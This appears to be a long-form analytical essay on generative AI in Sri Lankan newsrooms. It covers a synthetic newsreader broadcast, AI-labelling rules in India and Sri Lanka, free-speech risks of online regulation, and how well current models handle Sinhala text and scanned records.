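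The broadcast did less well on letting ethics govern the choice of technology. Marasinghe was proud to have shown that state media need not lag behind private channels, and Manikdiwela stressed how hard it was to do in Sinhala. Samarasinghe did say that AI needs careful use, but as a warning about people with bad intentions. Unless there was a notice on air, the broadcast also failed to help audiences tell authentic from synthetic content, because a newspaper report on Monday does not reach everyone who watched on Sunday. Gunawardene's remaining point, about AI governance and bargaining with technology companies, hardly applies to a single bulletin.

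The damage, if any, is that viewers can infer less from seeing a familiar face. The news itself may have been accurate, and newsreaders read scripts that other people write anyway. After Gunaratne posted a selfie with his double, some people asked whether it would undermine trust in the news, and he felt "a sense of personal loss" along with his delight. Ten months later the central bank was warning the public about fake videos of its governor, and a broadcaster that has shown viewers an unannounced copy of a trusted presenter is badly placed to teach them to spot such fakes.

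A label would have satisfied the four points but not the full Charter. Under its seventh principle, media outlets should refrain from "realistically impersonating actual individuals", with no exception for labelled copies. This is the short version's most significant omission. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union was one of the Charter's original signatories, and Gunawardene cites its membership as a reason for South Asian broadcasters to take the Charter seriously. Yet the union welcomed the Rupavahini copies as historic in its own article.

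### Labels and the law

An AI label can be a caption on a picture, a spoken notice or data inside the file that software can read. A caption is easy to understand but also easy to crop out. Hidden data survives cropping better, but a screenshot can remove it, and most viewers never look for it.

Gunawardene cites two Indian measures on labelling AI content. In March 2024 the information technology ministry advised online platforms to label AI-generated content, especially where it could spread misinformation. From January 2025 the Election Commission required parties and candidates to label campaign material that AI had generated or significantly altered. Neither measure imposed a general duty on newsrooms, and he writes that disclosure remained voluntary in all other cases, including all those in Sri Lanka. A few outlets disclosed their use of AI, but many did not.

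India has since gone much further. Rules in force from 20 February 2026 require platforms to label synthetic material and record its origin, and to remove unlawful content within three hours of a valid notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The definition of synthetic material in Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) covers sound, images and video, so it would not include an article written by ChatGPT.

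Sri Lanka appears to have no equivalent. The draft media policy, which cites the Paris Charter, calls for media organisations, technology providers and regulators to agree on labelling protocols. Under Hattotuwa's more specific guidelines, outlets would tell audiences when AI had substantially generated, altered, translated or summarised an item, but could cover routine uses such as transcription with a general statement. This distinction is sensible because readers would soon learn to ignore labels if they appeared on every story that used a machine-made transcript.

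Gunawardene seems to want a legal duty to label. He complains in the Daily FT that regulators in the region have been too slow to require labels, and adds that many outlets treat ethics as optional. However, he does not describe a law, a penalty or an enforcer, and his older work gives him reason to be careful about all three.

In his 2018 keynote, he argued that the executive and the defence establishment should not decide alone how to regulate social media. The military was then calling for rules on misinformation and had described falsehoods aimed at it as a national security concern. He preferred that users and platforms police content under agreed standards, but admitted this would be hard with hundreds of languages and tens of millions of new items a day. He also quoted David Kaye, then the United Nations expert on free expression, who opposed laws that criminalise online criticism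 of governments or make companies judge what is illegal without court oversight.

The warning became more relevant in January 2024, when parliament passed the Online Safety Bill, which proposed jail terms for posting content that a five-member commission considers illegal. Opposition politicians and activists said it would muzzle free speech, according to Reuters' *Sri Lanka parliament passes bill to regulate online content* (2024). Lidings' *Two Years Since the Enactment of the Online Safety Act* reports that the law was still controversial two years later and that amendments were under discussion.

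Gunawardene can consistently favour a duty to label while fearing a power to delete, because labelling is milder and leaves the content up. But governments tend to combine the two. India put labels and three-hour removals into the same set of rules, and a platform with three hours to judge a complaint will often find it safer to remove a legitimate post than to defend it. Labelling alone still requires someone to decide when an alteration is significant, and an official could apply that test strictly to a cartoon of the president and loosely to a government advertisement.

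The draft policy proposes co-regulation, in which the industry helps to set standards and the law makes rulings binding. An independent commission would apply the standards, and most of its board would come from the media, universities and civil society. The draft rejects censorship before publication and leaves courts to review the legality of published material. A labelling rule would fit well in this system if the commission were really independent.

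That is a large condition. Daily FT's *Govt. involvement in media regulation risky* (2025) reports that the Editors' Guild left the policy committee in July 2025, citing contradictory statements by ministry officials. The draft also supports a chartered institute for media professionals, and in June 2026 the government published a bill to create one. The Collective for Social Media Declaration's *The Proposed Chartered Institute of Media Professionals of Sri Lanka (Bill)* (2026) objects that the minister would influence the interim council, that the bill covers people who post on YouTube and TikTok, and that it leaves "professional misconduct" undefined. This is an opponent's reading of the bill, but it describes the kind of overreach Gunawardene feared in 2018, and his own committee recommended the institute.

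## Why language and missing data limit AI in Sri Lanka

Even with good rules, a newsroom gains little from AI tools that cannot read the country's records or write well in its main language. Gunawardene raises both problems at the end of his Daily FT column. He credits Helani Galpaya with the point that much of South Asia's public data is on paper or in forms that software cannot read, and adds that officials keep some digital records off the web because of "absurd bureaucratic limitations". He also writes that Sinhala is a low-resource language, meaning that it has limited text and linguistic resources for training AI models, so generative AI produces worse results in Sinhala than in English or Chinese.

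The language gap has probably narrowed a good deal since May 2025. The data problem depends more on Sri Lankan officials, and better AI solves only part of it.

### Why chatbots are weaker in Sinhala

About 17 million people in Sri Lanka speak Sinhala, and they have put far less text online than English speakers. The early 2023 version of OSCAR, a collection of web text that developers use to train multilingual models, had only 2.6 gigabytes of Sinhala, less than 1 percent of the total. Models can apply some of what they learn from English to other languages, so the shortage does most harm on subjects that people discuss mainly in Sinhala. Sinhala belongs to the same Indo-Aryan family as Hindi, but Indian language projects leave it out, according to *Sinhala Physical Common Sense Reasoning Dataset for Global PIQA* (de Silva and Ranathunga, 2026).

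Models also split Sinhala into more tokens than English. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, keeps common strings of letters whole, and the most common strings in its training text are usually English. *Separate Before You Compress* (Darshana, 2026) gives the example of ශ්‍රී ලංකාව, Sinhala for "Sri Lanka", which becomes 4 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer, 7 with the one for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 13 with the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Over a large set of test sentences, OpenAI's tokenizer used 3.3 tokens per Sinhala word and 1.4 per English word. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) lists the same tokenizer for GPT-5.4, a much newer model.

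AI companies charge developers by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a long Sinhala document costs more than an English one and reaches that limit sooner. The difference for a whole article is smaller than the count per word suggests, because Sinhala often uses one word where English uses two, as in ලංකාවේ, "in Lanka". Darshana argues that splitting words into more tokens also damages a model's understanding. That may be true, but DeepSeek-V3 splits Sinhala the most of these three models and still does well in Sinhala on the tests below.

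Developers also have fewer ways to find and correct mistakes in Sinhala. Many tests for smaller languages are translated from English and can be poorly worded. For *SinhalaMMLU* (2025), Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues had two Sinhala speakers rate how naturally science questions were worded. Questions from Sri Lankan exams scored 97 out of 100, while translated ones scored 71. One translation spelled "plasmolysis" phonetically instead of using the term Sri Lankan pupils learn.

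An early workaround was translation. In March 2023 the online retailer Kapruka launched a free Sinhala version of ChatGPT. Its founder, Dulith Herath, told the Daily Mirror (2023) that he had "only" written the necessary "transformers and translators" using existing open-source tools. This opened ChatGPT to people with little English, but translation errors can distort the question sent to the chatbot or the answer that comes back.

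Later models still had this problem to some extent. When de Silva and Ranathunga tested GPT-5 mini in September 2025, they noticed that it translated Sinhala questions into English before reasoning about them. It mistook *bath kolaya*, the thin plastic sheet Sri Lankans wrap rice in, for a banana leaf, and so got the answer wrong.

### The same prompt in two languages

As "a simple test" of the language gap, Gunawardene suggests giving ChatGPT the same prompt in English and in a local language. This is a good first check because it takes a few minutes, can use the journalist's own subject, and will expose a tool that invents words or drifts off topic.

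It is weak evidence of how reliable a model is, though. In *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages*, Kishanthan, Thushalika and colleagues (2026) gave four models 150 maths problems in each of English, Sinhala and Tamil. DeepSeek-V3 solved 94 percent of the Sinhala problems, so a journalist who tried just one would probably have seen a correct answer and learned nothing about the nine it got wrong.

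A correct answer can also hide a misunderstanding. One of de Silva and Ranathunga's questions was about *dan*, a small wild fruit whose seed people throw away. GPT-5 mini mistook it for a jackfruit seed and reached the right answer because of the mistake.

The result also depends on who judges the answers. A professional Sinhala writer may notice every clumsy phrase in the Sinhala answer but miss a false date in the English one. The script also matters, because many Sri Lankans type Sinhala in Latin letters. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends writing in a language's own script for the best results. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Language Models on Unicode and Romanized Sinhala* (2026) notes that researchers had not previously compared models thoroughly across the two scripts.

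A newsroom could improve the test in an afternoon. It could write twenty questions with known answers from its own reporting and ask each one several times in both languages. Two bilingual colleagues could then mark the answers separately. The newsroom would also need to record the model and the date, because companies often replace their models.

### Test results from 2025 and 2026

Pramodya and colleagues give a fair picture of the tools available when Gunawardene wrote. They tested 26 models on 7,044 multiple-choice questions from Sri Lankan school materials and exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 68 percent right and GPT-4o 63 percent, while a large Llama 3.1 model got 26 percent, little better than guessing. On 1,608 questions about Sri Lankan culture and the Sinhala language, Claude and GPT-4o both fell to 39 percent. The exam had no English version, so the scores show that the models are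 weak in Sinhala but not how much better they would do in English.

The maths study does measure it. Fluent speakers wrote each problem separately in each language to avoid translation errors. All four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4) did better in English. They handled simple arithmetic well in every language but were less accurate on problems with mixed units. In one case Claude correctly interpreted "2 ms" as two milliseconds in English but as two seconds in Sinhala, which made its answer a thousand times too large. A reporter checking an electricity contract could get the same kind of error with kilowatts and megawatts. Kishanthan and colleagues used only 25 problems of each type, so one problem changes a score for that type by four points.

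Newer results are better. For *LKValues* (2026), Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues surveyed 205 people to identify values most of them endorsed, then wrote 1,000 questions about situations that involve those values. For each question, the model decides whether one, both or neither of two statements is justifiable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | English | Sinhala |
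|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.1 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.4 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 63.9 |
| Command R | 71.1 | 28.6 |

The gap between English and Sinhala scores has nearly disappeared in the best models but is still wide in some older ones. Google's Gemma improved from 87 to 96 percent in Sinhala in one generation. The test itself may make the gap look smaller, because the researchers wrote the questions in Sinhala and had Gemini translate them into English, which could have lowered the models' English scores by a few points. At least one model, DeepSeek-V3, already had only a small gap on this task when Gunawardene wrote his column.

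The size of the gap now also depends on which model a newsroom can afford. Late in 2026, Anthropic published its models' scores on a general knowledge test in 15 languages, which did not include Sinhala. In Yoruba, a Nigerian language that also has little digital text, its strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 98.5 percent of its English score, but the small Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 87 percent of its own English score. In 2025, de Silva and Ranathunga tried the free GPT-5 mini, which got 71 of 110 Sinhala questions right. Guessing would have got about 55 right.

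So the gap has probably narrowed for understanding Sinhala and answering questions in it, especially in the best models. How much is uncertain, because nobody seems to have run the same test in both languages on the models of May 2025 and on today's. These scores also come from tests in which models choose an option or work out a number, while Gunawardene was talking about the quality of what the tools write. A model that picks the right statement 95 times in 100 may still write stiff or faulty Sinhala news copy.

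### A storeroom of paper records

Gunawardene writes that journalists can't use AI to analyse records that agencies keep on paper. That is true only until someone photographs them.

Suppose a reporter suspects that a provincial road authority gave most of its repair contracts to three builders. The contracts cover 1985 to 2015 and fill 2,000 pages of printed Sinhala in a storeroom. She first needs access, which she can request under Sri Lanka's 2016 right to information law, but officials can delay or refuse. If they agree, she can photograph four pages a minute and finish copying them in a little over eight hours.

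Software then has to turn the photographs into text, and its accuracy varies widely. In *Cross-Temporal Sinhala OCR*, Dilhara and Jayatilleke (2026) tested several programs on 202 pages of Sri Lankan legislation. On pages from the 1980s, the free program Tesseract had a word error rate of 70%, compared with 16% for Google's paid Document AI and 9% for a small model they had trained on similar pages. On pages from the 2010s, the rates were 25% for Tesseract, 2% for Document AI and 3% for the small model.

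The reporter should expect worse results than the researchers got, because they left out forms and tables, which are probably common in her contracts. They also made their reference text by correcting the output of Google's Document AI, so any error they missed was scored as correct.

Next she asks a chatbot to put each builder, date and price into a spreadsheet. One misread digit can turn a contract for 1.2 million rupees into one for 7.2 million. If the software spells a builder's name in two ways, the spreadsheet lists one builder as two and may hide the pattern she is looking for. She should compare a random hundred rows with the photographs to estimate the error rate, and check every contract she plans to mention in print.

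AI helps even more when records are already digital but hard for software to read. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) describes an attempt to extract speeches from nearly 800 PDFs of parliamentary proceedings. Tesseract handled the two-column pages badly, a version tuned for Sinhala failed on the Tamil passages, and Document AI cost too much. Gemini was better at handling the columns, mixed scripts and speakers' names.

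None of this helps if the road authority withholds its records. Records that officials withhold are now a harder problem than records kept on paper, but Gunawardene writes only one sentence about them.

### The AI divide and a seat at the table

Gunawardene concludes that journalists who have easy access to AI tools but no usable data will be on the wrong side of the "AI divide", the gap between people who can benefit from AI and people who can't. He asks South Asian media to stay engaged in global discussions of internet and AI governance, as the Paris Charter also does. He warns that if they don't, "no one else would speak for us". Indian language projects have left out Sinhala, which suggests that he is right.

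Attending international forums would do little about missing data, because no forum can make a Sri Lankan road authority open its files. That depends on ministries' scanning budgets and how they handle information requests, so an editor with time for one meeting should probably choose one in Colombo. In LIRNEasia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance is a concern Sri Lanka must address now* (2026), Merl Chandana wants the government to update its draft AI strategy, adopt it as official policy and give institutions clear responsibilities for carrying it out. Journalists could ask for that policy to include publishing public records as spreadsheets.

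International pressure is more promising on language, if the requests are specific. South Asian journalists could ask AI companies to publish their Sinhala scores on the test that Anthropic used, which has a Sinhala version. The translation is imperfect, but publishing the scores would give companies a reason to improve them.

Sri Lankan researchers have meanwhile built collections of their own. In *Sri Lanka Document Datasets*, Senaratna (2025) describes a free collection of 299,131 laws, judgments, parliamentary records, news items and other documents in Sinhala, Tamil and English, which he updates daily. *SinhaLegal* (2026) builds on the acts and bills in that collection. These collections save reporters a lot of searching, but they mostly contain material that was already published.

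In *SinLlama*, Aravinda, Sirajudeen and colleagues (2025) added Sinhala vocabulary to a small Llama model and trained it further on 10 million Sinhala sentences. Ada Derana's *AI researchers achieve landmark breakthrough in Sinhala AI* (2026) reports that a University of Moratuwa team adapted Llama using only two graphics processors and cut the average Sinhala sentence from 91 tokens to 23. In a blind evaluation, the team's model scored 4.5 out of 5 and the original Llama 3.1 scored 1. But Llama 3.1 is a weak baseline because it is poor at Sinhala, and the team's statement gives no scores for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

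Further training can also make a model worse. Muthugala and colleagues raised one small model's Sinhala score from 49 to 84 percent, but the same method lowered another's from 66 to 41. Gemma 4 scored 96 percent without this training. For accuracy alone, local datasets and tests are probably a better investment than local models, because every developer can use them. The Moratuwa team has released its 3.6 million question-and-answer pairs for free, and they may matter more than its model.

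### Dependence on foreign companies

The Moratuwa team has another reason to build a Sinhala model. It argues that companies in the United States or China control the training data, the safety rules and "ultimately the off-switch" of the tools Sri Lankans use, and that a change in foreign policy or prices could interrupt public services. Gunawardene does not make this argument in his column. He complains instead that the tools work badly in Sinhala.

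If ChatGPT wrote perfect Sinhala, that would settle Gunawardene's complaint about language. But it could also worsen the problem of dependence, since Sri Lankan newsrooms would probably rely on OpenAI more than they do now.

Models that anyone can download can reduce Sri Lanka's dependence on foreign AI companies. Both of the Sri Lankan models were built from Meta's Llama, so they still depend on foreign technology, but Meta can't switch off a copy that runs on a computer in Colombo. A newsroom can also run Gemma 4 on its own computers and use it on a whistleblower's document without sending the document to an outside company.
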